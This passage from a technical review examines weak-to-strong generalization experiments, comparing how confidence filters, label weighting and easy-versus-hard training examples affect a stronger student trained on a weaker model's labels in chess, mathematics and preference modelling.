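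The most successful remedy was further language-model training. Before training the student on weak labels, Burns and colleagues trained it to predict the text of all the replies in the comparison data, regardless of which ones people preferred. This raised PGR by about 10 to 20 points, even though the ceiling model received the same extra training.

This method is not a reliability estimate, because it doesn't score labels and treats good and bad replies alike. It probably helped by making the student more familiar with the kind of text it had to judge. Some of the replies came from humans or stronger models, which may also have given the student an advantage it would not have in the situation the experiment imitates.

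Stopping training at the best point, which requires the true labels, added about 5 points of PGR. Combining this with the extra training brought PGR to roughly 30% to 40%. Passing the labels through models of intermediate size, which had helped in chess, made no difference. Burns and colleagues report confidence-filter results only for language tasks and chess, so their experiments don't show whether the filter would have helped reward models.

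### A filter with perfect purity

Tao and Li tested what a perfect filter could achieve, though they did not filter by confidence. They trained OPT-1.3B on only the pairs where OPT-125M's labels matched the human labels. They also trained a student on only the pairs where the two disagreed, using OPT-125M's labels. The table shows the average score the separate reward model gave each student's replies. Before fine-tuning, the student scored about 2.2.

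| Weak labels used | Agreement with human labels | Score of the student's replies |
|---|---|---|
| All | 60.6% | 4.84 |
| Only those that matched the human choice | 100% | 4.78 |
| Only those that contradicted it | 0% | 4.01 |

Raising the share of labels that matched human choices from 61% to 100% did not improve the student. The filtered set was about 40% smaller, which may have offset some of the benefit, but the result is still discouraging for methods that aim only to find such labels.

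In the last row, labels that always contradicted people's preferences still produced more than two-thirds of the improvement. This may be partly because the student first learned to imitate the replies its supervisor had chosen. A pretrained model can learn a lot about answering questions from an ordinary reply, even if a person preferred the alternative. The score therefore measures more than whether the student learned the right preferences.

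Tao and Li also found that students trained on all the weak labels replied about as well as, or better than, students trained on human labels. They argue that accuracy on noisy human preferences is a questionable measure, and that researchers should judge the replies instead. If they are right, the model trained on human labels is no longer a ceiling, so PGR is no longer meaningful.

### Filtering by the score difference

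Afzali and colleagues, who also used HH-RLHF, tested the score difference most directly. They trained a small supervisor on 30% of the human comparisons and had it label the rest. They kept the pairs with the largest score differences and trained the student on them with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred replies more likely and rejected ones less likely without a separate reward model.

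The table shows how often a reward model rated the trained student's reply higher than one from a model trained only to imitate the chosen replies. A rate of 50% would mean no improvement.

| Supervisor → student | Data | Human labels | All weak labels | Top 75% | Top 50% | Top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M → OPT-1.3B | Harmless | 66.2 | 67.4 | 67.7 | 67.9 | 72.3 |
| | Helpful | 66.4 | 66.8 | 67.2 | 68.0 | 70.1 |
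| | Both | 64.4 | 65.9 | 66.9 | 67.5 | 67.7 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B → Qwen2.5-7B | Harmless | 65.1 | 66.9 | 66.7 | 68.4 | 70.6 |
| | Helpful | 54.4 | 52.3 | 51.5 | 55.2 | 58.7 |
| | Both | 61.8 | 63.2 | 64.9 | 68.4 | 71.3 |

In all six cases, the strictest filter produced the best student, which scored 1.8 to 8.1 points higher than the student trained on all the weak labels. Most of these gains are larger than the sampling error expected on tests of about 1,900 prompts. But they come from single training runs, so some could be due to luck in training.

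This is good evidence that the selected pairs were useful, but it doesn't show that their labels were more often correct. Pairs with a large score difference may also differ more obviously in quality, which could make them better training material even if all the labels were right. Training the student on human labels for the same pairs would separate these explanations. Training on a random 30% of the pairs would also be a useful comparison, because the filtered students took fewer training steps, and long training on noisy preferences can do harm.

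Tao and Li's results make the first alternative more plausible. Their perfect filter, which kept only labels that matched human choices, brought no improvement, while a filter based on the score difference did help. The two studies measured replies and trained their supervisors differently, so this comparison is only suggestive.

### Is weighting better than filtering?

Afzali and colleagues recommend keeping all the labels and multiplying each one's training loss by a weight:

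weight = 2 × (p − 0.5)

Here p is the supervisor's probability for the reply it prefers. In the two earlier examples, probabilities of 0.82 and 0.55 give weights of 0.64 and 0.10. If p is accurate, the weight equals the chance that the label is right minus the chance that it is wrong. The paper calls the weight "well-calibrated", but its argument shows only that the weight lies between 0 and 1.

Weighting beat the 30% filter in all six cases, by 0.6 to 12.1 points. Unfortunately, the weighted and filtered results seem to come from different sets of runs. The baseline trained on human labels shows the problem, here for the combined harmless and helpful data:

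| Supervisor → student | Human labels, filtering experiment | Top 30% | Human labels, weighting experiment | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M → OPT-1.3B | 64.4 | 67.7 | 71.5 | 69.9 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B → Qwen2.5-7B | 61.8 | 71.3 | 71.1 | 75.2 |

The human-label baseline was 7 to 9 points higher in the weighting experiment than in the filtering experiment, and this gap is larger than weighting's lead over filtering. Relative to the human baseline in its own experiment, filtering did better than weighting in both pairings. The results therefore don't prove that weighting works better than filtering, or that weighted labels beat human labels for the smaller student.

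Better labels could explain much of the reported average gain of 5.2 points over Tao and Li's method. Afzali and colleagues trained their own supervisor directly to score replies, and it agreed with human choices on about 64% of the combined data. Their version of Tao and Li's supervisor agreed on only 52%, although Tao and Li reported 60.6% for theirs.

A more useful comparison kept the same supervisor but changed the weighting formula. If p itself is the weight, a completely uncertain label still counts half as much as a certain one. With the Qwen models, this formula averaged 69.4%. The recommended formula, which gives completely uncertain labels zero weight, averaged 72.7% and was better on all three datasets, by 1.7 to 5.1 points. This supports giving doubtful preference labels very little weight, at least for one pair of models.

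In the study by Wen and colleagues, one of the AI agents' methods started with the more confident labels and another avoided the most confident ones, so these methods don't establish how to use a score difference.

### Confidence from crude rules

A large score difference may also reflect a shortcut. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) attributes weak-to-strong generalization to the student's wider knowledge, which lets it apply an objective to cases the supervisor knows nothing about. In such cases, the supervisor might still give two replies very different scores because one is longer or more polite.

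*Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* used simple rules as supervisors, such as choosing the longer reply or the one with fewer offensive words. A statistical model combined the rules' outputs into one label with a probability. Choosing the longer reply matched the human choice 70% of the time on MT-Bench, a small set of comparisons made mostly by graduate students, but only 52% of the time on HH-RLHF. The confidence a rule deserves can therefore vary greatly with the raters and replies.

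The rules' low accuracy also helps explain why filtering by confidence worked so poorly in that study, where the best reward model was trained without weak labels. The experiment used about 145,000 comparisons, so the data must have been HH-RLHF, the study's only dataset that large. None of the nine rules was right more than 60% of the time on it. Even if all nine applied to a pair, agreed, and made independent errors, the combined label would have only an 85% chance of being correct, well below the confidence cutoffs, which ranged from 0.985 to 0.995.

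The combined model must have been badly overconfident about these labels. Overconfidence alone wouldn't harm a filter that keeps a fixed number of labels, but here it probably distorted the ranking too. Three of the rules counted words from lists of offensive, harmful and "bad" terms. A single swear word could trigger more than one of these rules, and the model may have counted it as several pieces of evidence. Weak labels did help when there were few original labels.

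### Judging the steps of an argument

Reward models can also judge reasoning. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, which helps to catch a right answer reached by bad reasoning. Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026), in *DC-W2S*, trained one on biology questions, such as whether suppressing one gene in a certain type of cell changes the activity of another. Expert labels for millions of steps would be too expensive, so they used two kinds of weak supervisor:

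- A language model, Qwen3-32B, judged whether each step was correct. It did so three times, with different background information in the prompt.
- Smaller Qwen3 models continued the solution from each step eight times. The step counted as correct if the continuations usually reached the right final answer.

The researchers labeled each step by majority vote and then computed two reliability scores, neither of which uses the size of a score difference.

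The first score is agreement among the supervisors, defined as one minus the variance of their labels. If six supervisors all call a step correct, the variance is 0 and the score is 1. A five-to-one split gives 0.86, and an even split gives the minimum, 0.75.

The second score is the average of the first over the 20 steps with the most similar wording, taken from anywhere in the data. In one version, these steps also had to involve similar genes. The score doesn't depend on whether the 20 steps have the same label. If the supervisors unanimously called half of them correct and the other half incorrect, the score would still be 1. It therefore measures how much the supervisors agree on steps of a similar kind.

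Chan and colleagues divided the steps into four groups by whether each score was high or low, and trained students on different groups. To test a student, they had another model write eight solutions to each question and had the student choose one. The table gives the average F1 of the chosen answers on a cell type that was not in the student's training data.

| Agreement on the step itself | Agreement on similar steps | Trained on this group alone | Trained on this group and the high-high group |
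|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 63.4 | – |
| High | Low | 60.6 | 64.2 |
| Low | High | 57.5 | 64.7 |
| Low | Low | 52.4 | 64.2 |

Both scores appear to be informative. High agreement on the step itself raised F1 by 6 to 8 points, and high agreement on similar steps raised it by 3 to 5. However, the groups differed in size. The high-high group held about 62% of the labels in one version of the experiment, so some of its advantage may come from having more data.

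The last column gives weaker support for the scores. Adding any of the other three groups to the high-high group improved F1 by about a point, and the group with the lowest scores helped as much as the one on which the supervisors agreed. Steps with agreement only among their neighbours added 0.5 points more, but that difference is too small to show that the second score was needed.

The method for choosing whole solutions made the four groups as close as possible to equal in size, which deliberately kept many doubtful steps. The student reached an F1 of about 64.5 with 100,000 selected solutions, compared with 64.0 with all 351,000. Other selected sets gave between 61.3 and 64.6, so these results are better evidence that selection saves data than that it improves accuracy.

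DC-W2S differs from the usual weak-to-strong experiment in two ways. The student was smaller than the main judge (4 billion parameters versus 32 billion), although replacing that judge with a 4-billion-parameter model made almost no difference to the student. The supervisors also used the true final answer when they labelled the steps. Since the last step of each solution contains its answer, a student could do well on the test by learning to recognise right answers without learning to judge the reasoning.

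On another task, which asked about the effects of genetic variants on disease, the ranking of the groups also changed with the method of choosing neighbours. With one method, training only on the low-low group gave 85.2% accuracy, compared with 79.0% for the high-high group. With another, the high-high group led by 82.4% to 80.3%. The test had only a few hundred questions, so neither ranking is reliable.

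## Did the filters find correct labels, or only easy examples?

Weak supervisors make more mistakes on hard questions, so an estimate that picks out correct labels will usually pick out easy questions too. High purity can therefore mean that the filter separated right answers from wrong ones, or only that it separated easy questions from hard ones. In the second case, the student loses the hard questions, which may be the ones it most needs, and keeps many it could already answer.

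### How far difficulty alone can go

Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 easy questions with 90% accuracy and 1,000 hard ones with 30% accuracy. A score that depends only on difficulty gives every easy question a 1 and every hard question a 0. Keeping only the questions that score 1 raises label accuracy from 60% to 90%, and the score's AUC is 0.81. But equally hard questions get the same score whether their labels are correct or wrong.

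The trust functions of Uzunoğlu and colleagues had AUCs of 0.81 to 0.83 on Omni-MATH, but those figures alone don't show that the functions detected more than difficulty. The evidence from chess is better, because the supervisor's activations ranked the labels much better after the supervisor had written a move than before.

On Omni-MATH, the selection leaned heavily towards easy problems. The table shows which problems the filter kept when Qwen3-1.7B was the supervisor.

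| Difficulty level | Problems available | Problems kept | Kept labels that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 335 | 239 | 80% |
| 2 to 3 | 343 | 106 | 67% |
| 3 to 4 | 224 | 20 | 65% |
| 4 to 5 | 957 | 37 | 19% |
| 5 to 6 | 890 | 14 | 21% |

The filter kept 71% of the easiest problems and less than 3% of those at the two hardest levels. Of the 51 hard problems it kept, only about 10 had correct labels. With the larger supervisors, about 45% of the kept labels at those two levels were correct, but their filters also kept easy problems more often than hard ones.

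Uzunoğlu and colleagues don't report a separate AUC for each level, which would show how well the scores separated right from wrong answers to similar problems. But their random baseline for mathematics favoured the levels where the supervisor was more accurate, so difficulty probably explains less of the trust function's lead over naive training than this table might suggest.

### Stricter agreement on mathematics problems

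In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi and colleagues also found that filtering favored easier problems. Their filter kept questions on which enough of the supervisor's ten solutions agreed. As they raised the agreement cutoff, the average difficulty of the remaining MATH problems fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on the dataset's 1-to-5 scale, and the share on counting and probability fell from 10.8% to 4.3%.

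The next table shows the students' percentage accuracy at each cutoff. The naive students learned from single answers, while the others learned from the most common answer out of ten.

| Agreement required | Llama 3, GSM8K | DeepSeek, GSM8K | Llama 3, MATH | DeepSeek, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (naive) | 75.2 | 62.4 | 27.2 | 16.8 |
| 30% | 79.4 | 68.7 | 27.2 | 21.2 |
| 40% | 79.5 | 71.0 | 29.8 | 19.6 |
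| 50% | 79.0 | 69.7 | 30.0 | 17.6 |
| 60% | 80.1 | 70.4 | 31.4 | 15.8 |
| 70% | 80.3 | 71.1 | 34.4 | 16.4 |
| 80% | 80.1 | 69.1 | 33.2 | 15.0 |
| 90% | 80.1 | 68.4 | 32.6 | 12.0 |
| 100% | 78.2 | 67.6 | 22.6 | – |

The cutoff hardly mattered for Llama 3 on GSM8K. Raising it from 70% to 80% lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, or three test problems. Requiring all ten solutions to agree lowered accuracy by another two points.

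The losses on MATH were much larger. Llama 3 dropped from 34.4% to 22.6% when the cutoff rose from 70% to 100%, which left it slightly below its supervisor. DeepSeek did best with the loosest cutoff, and its score fell almost steadily as the cutoff rose. At the 90% cutoff, it roughly matched its supervisor's score of 11.4%.

Shi and colleagues attribute the decline to the loss of hard questions and varied topics. But stricter filters also leave less data, and these experiments don't separate the two effects. Each student made two passes through its training set in batches of 128, so 6,000 questions gave about 94 updates. A filter that kept a tenth of the questions would allow about nine updates. The DeepSeek supervisor rarely solved a MATH problem, so few of its answers can have had 90% agreement. The paper doesn't include a student trained on an equally small random sample of the questions,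 which would show how much of the decline came from size alone.

### Bringing the discarded questions back

Shi and colleagues' remedy is a second stage of training, which uses the student to label the questions its supervisor couldn't answer consistently:

1. Train the student on the labels that passed the first filter.
2. Have this student write several solutions to each discarded question.
3. Keep the questions on which enough of its solutions agree, with the most common answer as the label.
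4. Add these to the first training set, and train a fresh copy of the strong model on both.

By this stage the student is usually better than its supervisor, so its labels for the hard questions should be better too. With Llama 3 on MATH, the combined set was close to the original in difficulty and range of topics.

The researchers also tried adding all the discarded questions with the student's answers, without the second filter. These are the results for Llama 3 on GSM8K.

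| First cutoff | First stage only | Second stage, filtered | Second stage, unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 79.0 | 80.9 | 78.3 |
| 60% | 80.1 | 81.5 | 78.8 |
| 70% | 80.3 | 81.2 | 80.3 |
| 80% | 80.1 | 80.7 | 79.6 |

The unfiltered version restored more hard questions than any other, but its accuracy never exceeded the first stage's and was lower in three of the four cases. Hard questions therefore helped only when the filter had removed the least consistent answers.

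The filtered column is too favourable because each figure is the best result from four second-stage cutoffs. For a fairer comparison, the next table uses the paper's full results and compares every second-stage run with the first-stage student it started from.

| Student and test | Second-stage runs | Runs that beat the first stage | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 16 | 16 | +0.8 |
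| DeepSeek, GSM8K | 16 | 12 | +1.0 |
| Llama 3, MATH | 15 | 4 | −1.0 |
| DeepSeek, MATH | 13 | 8 | +0.1 |

With Llama 3, the second stage improved performance at every filtering threshold on GSM8K but made most runs worse on MATH, although Shi and colleagues say that it consistently improved performance across all thresholds. The MATH result fits poorly with their explanation, because MATH is where they measured the loss of difficulty and variety, and the second stage largely reversed that loss.

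The MATH test had only 500 problems, so some of this may be noise. When the researchers retested ten of the DeepSeek runs on 5,000 problems, nine beat the first stage, and the average gain across all ten was 1.6 points. The gains were largest where the first filter had hurt accuracy most. With a first cutoff of 50%, DeepSeek's accuracy on the larger test rose from 16.8% to between 18.4% and 20.5%. The discarded questions were useful there, but the second stage also added data, so more training may explain part of the gain.

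The researchers also ran a third round, repeating the process with the second-stage student, but only with DeepSeek. On each benchmark, only one of three cutoffs improved on the second stage, by 0.8 points on GSM8K and 0.6 on MATH.

### The chess controls

In the chess experiments, every student trained on 50,000 puzzles, so the amount of data can't explain differences between filters. Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that the trust function chose puzzles with lower Lichess ratings than random selection or the confidence filters. They ran two controls with the Qwen3 supervisor. The first used random puzzles with the same mix of ratings as the trust function's selection. The second kept the trust function's puzzles but replaced the supervisor's moves with the dataset's solutions.

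| Student | Random puzzles, weak labels | Same ratings as the filter, weak labels | Filter's puzzles, weak labels | Filter's puzzles, true labels | Random puzzles, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 22.1 | 24.8 | 25.4 | 24.8 | 23.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0 | 29.7 | 35.4 | 35.3 | 36.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.7 | 32.7 | 38.0 | 36.2 | 37.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 38.1 | 35.9 | 44.1 | 43.6 | 39.9 |

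Matching the ratings reproduced 82% of the filter's gain for the 1.7-billion-parameter student and 32% for the 4-billion-parameter one. It reproduced none of the gain for the two largest students, which did slightly worse than with ordinary random puzzles. Easier puzzles may have helped the small students, but they don't explain why the filter helped the large ones.

The researchers describe the labels in the matched set as about as accurate as those in the random set. But the matched set has more low-rated puzzles, so its labels would probably be more accurate if the supervisor made fewer mistakes on such puzzles. If they were, part of the small students' gain came from label accuracy rather than from easier puzzles. The large students' result would then be even stronger evidence against the difficulty explanation, because they gained nothing from a set with both easier puzzles and better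 labels.

The second control changed only the 4.7% of labels that didn't match the dataset. This lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 1.8 points. The few remaining errors were therefore not reducing the students' accuracy, so the choice of examples mattered more than those errors did.

Some of the "errors" may have been good moves, because a dataset that lists one solution per puzzle will count an equally good alternative as wrong. The researchers used Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any human player, to compare the supervisor's move with the dataset's solution where the two differed. Stockfish often rated the supervisor's move higher, and 66.1% of the moves the filter had kept led to a winning mate.

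### Correct labels or better puzzles?

Uzunoğlu and colleagues conclude from the second control that the main gains came from data selection. That is true if selection includes choosing puzzles with correct labels, but the same table suggests that having correct labels mattered more on average than which puzzles were chosen.

The filter's lead over naive training averaged 5.5 points across the four students. Giving the random puzzles true labels accounts for 3.8 of those points. Switching from random puzzles to the filter's puzzles, with true labels in both cases, adds 0.9. The last 0.8 comes from using the supervisor's moves instead of the dataset's.

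The effects of true labels and of the filter's choice of puzzles varied widely between students. For the 4-billion-parameter student, true labels added 9.3 points and the choice of puzzles subtracted 1.0. For the largest student, true labels added only 1.8 points and the choice of puzzles added 3.7. The puzzles' low ratings can't explain why they helped the largest student, since random puzzles with the same ratings made it worse.

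One possible explanation is that the filter's puzzles were more consistent with each other. For each training set, the researchers computed how every example would change the student's last-layer activations, and found that the changes from the trust function's examples pointed in fewer separate directions. This could make training more efficient, but it could also mean that the set was less varied, which Shi and colleagues blamed for their students' decline.

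These comparisons come from single training runs, and chess results seem to vary by a couple of points. In another of the paper's experiments, doubling the random puzzles with true labels from 25,000 to 50,000 lowered the 1.7-billion-parameter student's accuracy by 0.8 points and the 4-billion-parameter student's by 2.4. The small differences in the table are therefore weak evidence, but the 8-point gain for the 4-billion-parameter student and the 6-point gain for the largest are more convincing.

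### Why strict filtering hurt in mathematics but not in chess

Both filters favoured easy examples, yet the chess students did well and some of the mathematics students got worse. The most likely reason is the supply of questions. Lichess has so many puzzles that the trust function could be selective and still fill a training set of 50,000. The mathematics experiments started with only 6,000 or 7,000 questions, so each increase in purity left less training data.

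The students also started with different abilities. None of the chess students could solve puzzles in the required format before training, so they could learn even from easy puzzles. Llama 3 and DeepSeek had probably already learned much of the simpler mathematics in pretraining.

A third possibility is that the filter did hurt the chess students' performance on hard puzzles, but the effect doesn't show in the overall test score. Uzunoğlu and colleagues report accuracy for all the test puzzles together, not by rating. A student could improve a lot on easy and medium puzzles without improving on hard ones, as happened in an earlier chess experiment with perfect labels.

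### Easy examples with perfect labels

Burns and colleagues trained models on true solutions to chess puzzles rated below a cutoff, which they set between 800 and 1300. These models did better overall on the test than models without this training, and often did better on puzzles rated 1500 or higher. But on puzzles rated 2000 or higher, they did no better, and sometimes slightly worse. The models without this training were hard to beat because their pretraining data had included chess games.

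The models had no wrong labels to learn from, so label noise can't explain their lack of progress on hard puzzles. If a perfect reliability estimate kept only easy examples, models trained on them would probably also fail to improve on hard puzzles.

On language tasks, harder training examples generally raised accuracy, but the smaller models' accuracy usually began to fall once the examples were too hard for them.

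The result also depended on how the researchers measured difficulty. They used GPT-4 to pick the easier question in each pair, then trained models on only the easiest 30% or 50%. By this measure, training on easy examples worked much better. Burns and colleagues warn that noise in the ratings could be responsible. GPT-4 tended to rate long questions as hard, although the extra context can make them easier for a small model, so the "easy" and "hard" sets may each have included many misclassified questions.

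### The case that easy data is enough

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They compared models that learned from easy examples with models that learned from hard ones, and tested both on hard questions. Their measure works like recovery, but with hard training data as the standard:

Supervision gap recovered = (easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained)

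Suppose an untrained model gets 50% of the hard questions right, a model trained on easy examples gets 58%, and one trained on hard examples gets 60%. Training on easy examples then gives 80% of the improvement that training on hard examples gives.

The questions covered school and university science, general knowledge and grade-school mathematics. The researchers graded their difficulty by school year, number of reasoning steps, expert ratings and several other measures. With Llama-2-70B, easy examples usually recovered 70% to 100% of the gap. Learning the answer format doesn't fully explain this, because trivially simple examples in the same format gave different results.

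The models learned from only eight or ten examples in the prompt, or from 160 training examples. Hase and colleagues argue that the examples brought out knowledge the model already had rather than teaching it new skills. If so, a filter can safely drop hard questions whenever the student can already answer them. Chess puzzles may be different, because a model trained on many games still has to learn to find the best move.

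One experiment resembles the choice that a filter makes. Hard training examples had wrong labels twice as often as easy ones, and the models were then tested on university-level science questions. Training on easy examples became the better choice once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong. Weak supervisors often mislabel far more than 20% of hard questions, which supports dropping those labels. However, the wrong labels in this experiment were artificial, and a real supervisor's mistakes may follow patterns that a student can learn.

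Larger differences in difficulty weakened the effect. When the test questions were at university level, replacing 8th-grade science examples with 3rd-grade ones reduced the share of the gap recovered from 74% to 57%. The 3rd-grade examples still helped, but they were no longer nearly as good as hard ones.

### Later results

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, challenged the optimistic view. They judged difficulty by the results of thousands of language models, using a method from educational testing called item response theory. It gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty β, and estimates both together from

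P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. If its ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73%.

The researchers sorted the questions in six datasets into ten groups by difficulty, fine-tuned models on one group at a time, and tested them on the other nine. The gains were largest on groups close in difficulty to the training group and shrank as the difference grew. When the difference was large, the fine-tuned models sometimes did worse than models that had not been fine-tuned. This happened in both directions, so training on hard questions did not guarantee good results on easy ones.

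These difficulty estimates matched human ones poorly. The strongest correlation with a human measure was 0.56, for answer length in MATH, and many were close to zero. Kordi and colleagues suggest this as one reason for the earlier results, since a set that is easy for people may contain many questions that are hard for models. The mismatch also weakens the chess control, which matched puzzles by how well human players did on them. That control rules out human difficulty as the explanation for the large students' gains, but the filter may still have chosen puzzles that were easy for models.

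Some of the study's groups were tiny, with 117 questions each in ARC and about 76 in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems based on short stories. The models had already been trained to follow instructions, so fine-tuning them for five passes on so few questions may have damaged existing abilities. The study also didn't train any model on a mixture of difficulties, so it shows that narrow training sets transfer poorly but doesn't directly show that a mixture would do better.

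*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) studies on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own answers and a teacher model gives feedback on them. Students trained only on grade-school problems, or only on very hard ones, generally did worse than students trained on a varied mixture. The three sets came from different sources, so they differed in more than difficulty.

The training method may matter too. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training on short planning problems and other easy tasks improved performance on harder versions with every method except plain supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to copy the given answers. The reinforcement learning method GRPO worked best. Kordi and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, as did most of the weak-to-strong experiments on filtering, so the students in these studies may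 have depended especially on how difficult their examples were. But Hase and colleagues found good transfer with supervised fine-tuning, so the method can't be the whole explanation.

### Which easy examples teach something hard

Two theoretical accounts suggest that the proportion of easy examples may be the wrong thing to measure. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) divides examples into those with only easy clues, those with only hard clues, and those with both. Examples with both, which the paper calls overlap points, let a student model learn more than its supervisor has learned.

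A product review might contain both the word "awful" and an ironic compliment. A weak supervisor that misses the irony can still label the review as negative because of "awful". A stronger student trained on this label can learn what the irony means, and then correctly label a review in which irony is the only clue. A review that just says "awful" has an equally reliable label, but the student can't learn anything about irony from it.

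*From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves a version of this for simple neural networks. It also finds that, with plenty of data, the student quickly learns both the easy and the hard clues from correctly labelled examples. But if training continues, wrong labels on examples with only hard clues can make the student forget what it has learned. This is a reason to remove hard examples that the supervisor labelled wrongly, even if hard examples are valuable in general.

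The theory could explain why one filter helps and another doesn't, even when both have high purity and keep mostly easy questions. In the theory, the student learns about hard questions from overlap points, so a filter should help more if it keeps many of them than if it keeps only the simplest examples. The 2024 paper proposes a way to find overlap points, but the weak-to-strong filters in the chess and mathematics experiments didn't select for them. A supervisor can be equally confident about an overlap point and a simple example, so its confidence alone isn't enough to choose between them.

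## How did the results depend on the gap between supervisor and student?

A more capable student can correct more of its supervisor's mistakes, but it also has more accuracy to lose by copying them. Either effect could change how much a reliability estimate helps. Comparing results is difficult, partly because researchers use the word "gap" for three different quantities:

- The supervisor's accuracy. A "large gap" sometimes just means that many labels are wrong.
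- The difference in size, measured in parameters or pretraining compute.
- The distance in accuracy between the supervisor and the strong ceiling, which is the denominator of PGR.

### Why the three can differ

In the experiments by Uzunoğlu and colleagues, the larger supervisor was not always more accurate. OLMo2-1B is larger than Qwen3-0.6B and solved more of the chess test puzzles (28.5% against 6.9%), but its accuracy on multiple-choice questions was lower (43.1% against 52.6%).

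A larger size difference between supervisor and student doesn't always put the ceiling further above the supervisor. The largest Qwen3 student had 23 times as many parameters as its supervisor, and the Qwen3 ceiling in multiple choice was 34 points above the supervisor. The largest OLMo2 student had 13 times as many parameters as its supervisor, but the OLMo2 ceiling in multiple choice was 38 points above. In one mathematics pairing, the supervisor and student started as the same 8-billion-parameter model, but the ceiling was 9.5 points above the supervisor.

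A larger model can be weaker than a smaller one. In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) pretrained a two-layer and an eight-layer neural network on practice tasks, then had the smaller network label data for the larger one. With ten practice tasks of 2,000 examples each, the larger network learned better features and outperformed its supervisor. With five tasks of 250 examples each, it learned worse features and was less accurate than its supervisor.

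### Naive training

In the language tasks of Burns and colleagues, naive PGR rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student. It was above 20% even when the student had many orders of magnitude more compute, and often above 50% for the largest students. In chess, PGR also rose with supervisor size but fell as the student grew. It was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40% when the two models were close in size. On preference comparisons, PGR was usually about 10%, even when the gap between supervisor and student was fairly small.

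Some chess students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model without fine-tuning. PGR doesn't show these losses because it uses the supervisor's accuracy as its baseline. Recovery would be negative in these cases, since it is measured from the model's accuracy before fine-tuning.

A student with a lower PGR isn't necessarily less accurate. In the ImageNet experiment, AlexNet supervised two students, and the more accurate one had the lower PGR (41.5%, compared with 57.8%) because its ceiling was 11 points higher.

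In chess, PGR doesn't always fall as the student gets larger, either. In the 2026 experiments, naive PGR was 67% for the smallest OLMo2 student and 35% and 38% for the larger two, whose ceilings were about 15 points higher. With the Qwen3 supervisor, naive PGR was 46% for the smallest student and between 68% and 95% for the other four.

Results may have been better on language tasks because large models already knew how to do them. Burns and colleagues found that their largest models did many of these tasks about as well with five worked examples in the prompt as after fine-tuning on true labels. Weak labels might be enough to show such a model which task to do. The models had also seen chess games in pretraining, but the moves people played in them were not always the best ones.

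### Copying errors and resisting them

On preference comparisons, students close to their supervisors in compute usually kept improving throughout training. With a larger gap, accuracy often rose at first, then began to fall well before the student had seen every example once. These students were learning patterns in the supervisor's errors and applying them to new examples, not just memorizing individual wrong labels.

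The same thing happened in the language tasks, where the decline also cost more PGR when the gap was large.

Yet larger students repeated fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller students did. This is compatible with the previous finding, which came from comparing a student with itself earlier in training rather than with students of other sizes.

Suppose a supervisor gets 40 of 100 yes-or-no questions wrong. A small student repeats 32 of those errors throughout training, while a large student repeats 16 halfway through and 24 at the end. If both students get the other 60 questions right, the large student's accuracy falls from 84% to 76%, while the small student's stays at 68%. The large student may decline more because it has more correct answers to lose when it trains on the weak labels.

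Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may have trouble fitting the errors of other pretrained models. The lower agreement with supervisor errors doesn't establish this by itself, because larger students may know more answers. On a yes-or-no question, a student that doesn't repeat the supervisor's error must give the right answer.

Another, more direct test of imitation used simple classifiers on a language model's activations for science questions. When the supervisor used only some of the features available to the student, the student could copy it exactly and barely outperformed it. When the same share of labels was wrong but the errors were random, the student was much more accurate than its labels.

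In a more extreme test, Burns and colleagues added the weak label to each prompt as the user's opinion. Average PGR fell from about 20% to almost zero with naive training, and from about 80% to 5% with the auxiliary confidence loss. They warn that future models may be very good at predicting human errors, in which case the resistance to copying supervisor errors they found in larger students may not carry over to human supervision.

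*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) offers an explanation of when a student avoids copying its supervisor's errors. In its example, the supervisor is a pair of rules that label any document containing "incredible" as positive and any containing "horrible" as negative. A student that only counts words can reproduce these rules exactly, including their mistakes. A student whose pretrained features capture meaning treats similar documents alike, so copying a wrong label would also make it misjudge similar documents that have correct labels. The theory therefore predicts that students will correct more errors when wrongly labelled examples have many correctly labelled neighbours. Whether two documents count as similar for a student depends on its features, which size alone doesn't determine.

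The number of weak labels may also matter. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) predicts that the student gains most from an intermediate number, and cites experiments in which too many labels eventually removed the gain even when the gap was large. If so, a filter could help simply by leaving fewer labels, which is another reason to compare training sets of equal size. The chess results are inconclusive on this point. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues doubled the number of puzzles the trust function selected, from 25,000 to 50,000, accuracy fell by 2.0 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter student and rose by 1.9 points for the 4-billion-parameter one.

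### Does disagreement predict the gain?

For tasks with numerical answers, Charikar and colleagues prove that

supervisor's error − student's error ≥ misfit,

where the errors and the misfit are average squared differences, and the misfit compares the student's answers with the supervisor's. If the supervisor's error is 5 and the misfit is 2, the student's error is at most 3.

The proof assumes that the student can represent the true function, and that training finds the closest fit to the weak labels among all the functions the student can represent. It also assumes that the student can represent any weighted average of two of these functions, which holds when only a final linear layer is trained. Under these conditions, the student's answers are closer to the truth than the supervisor's.

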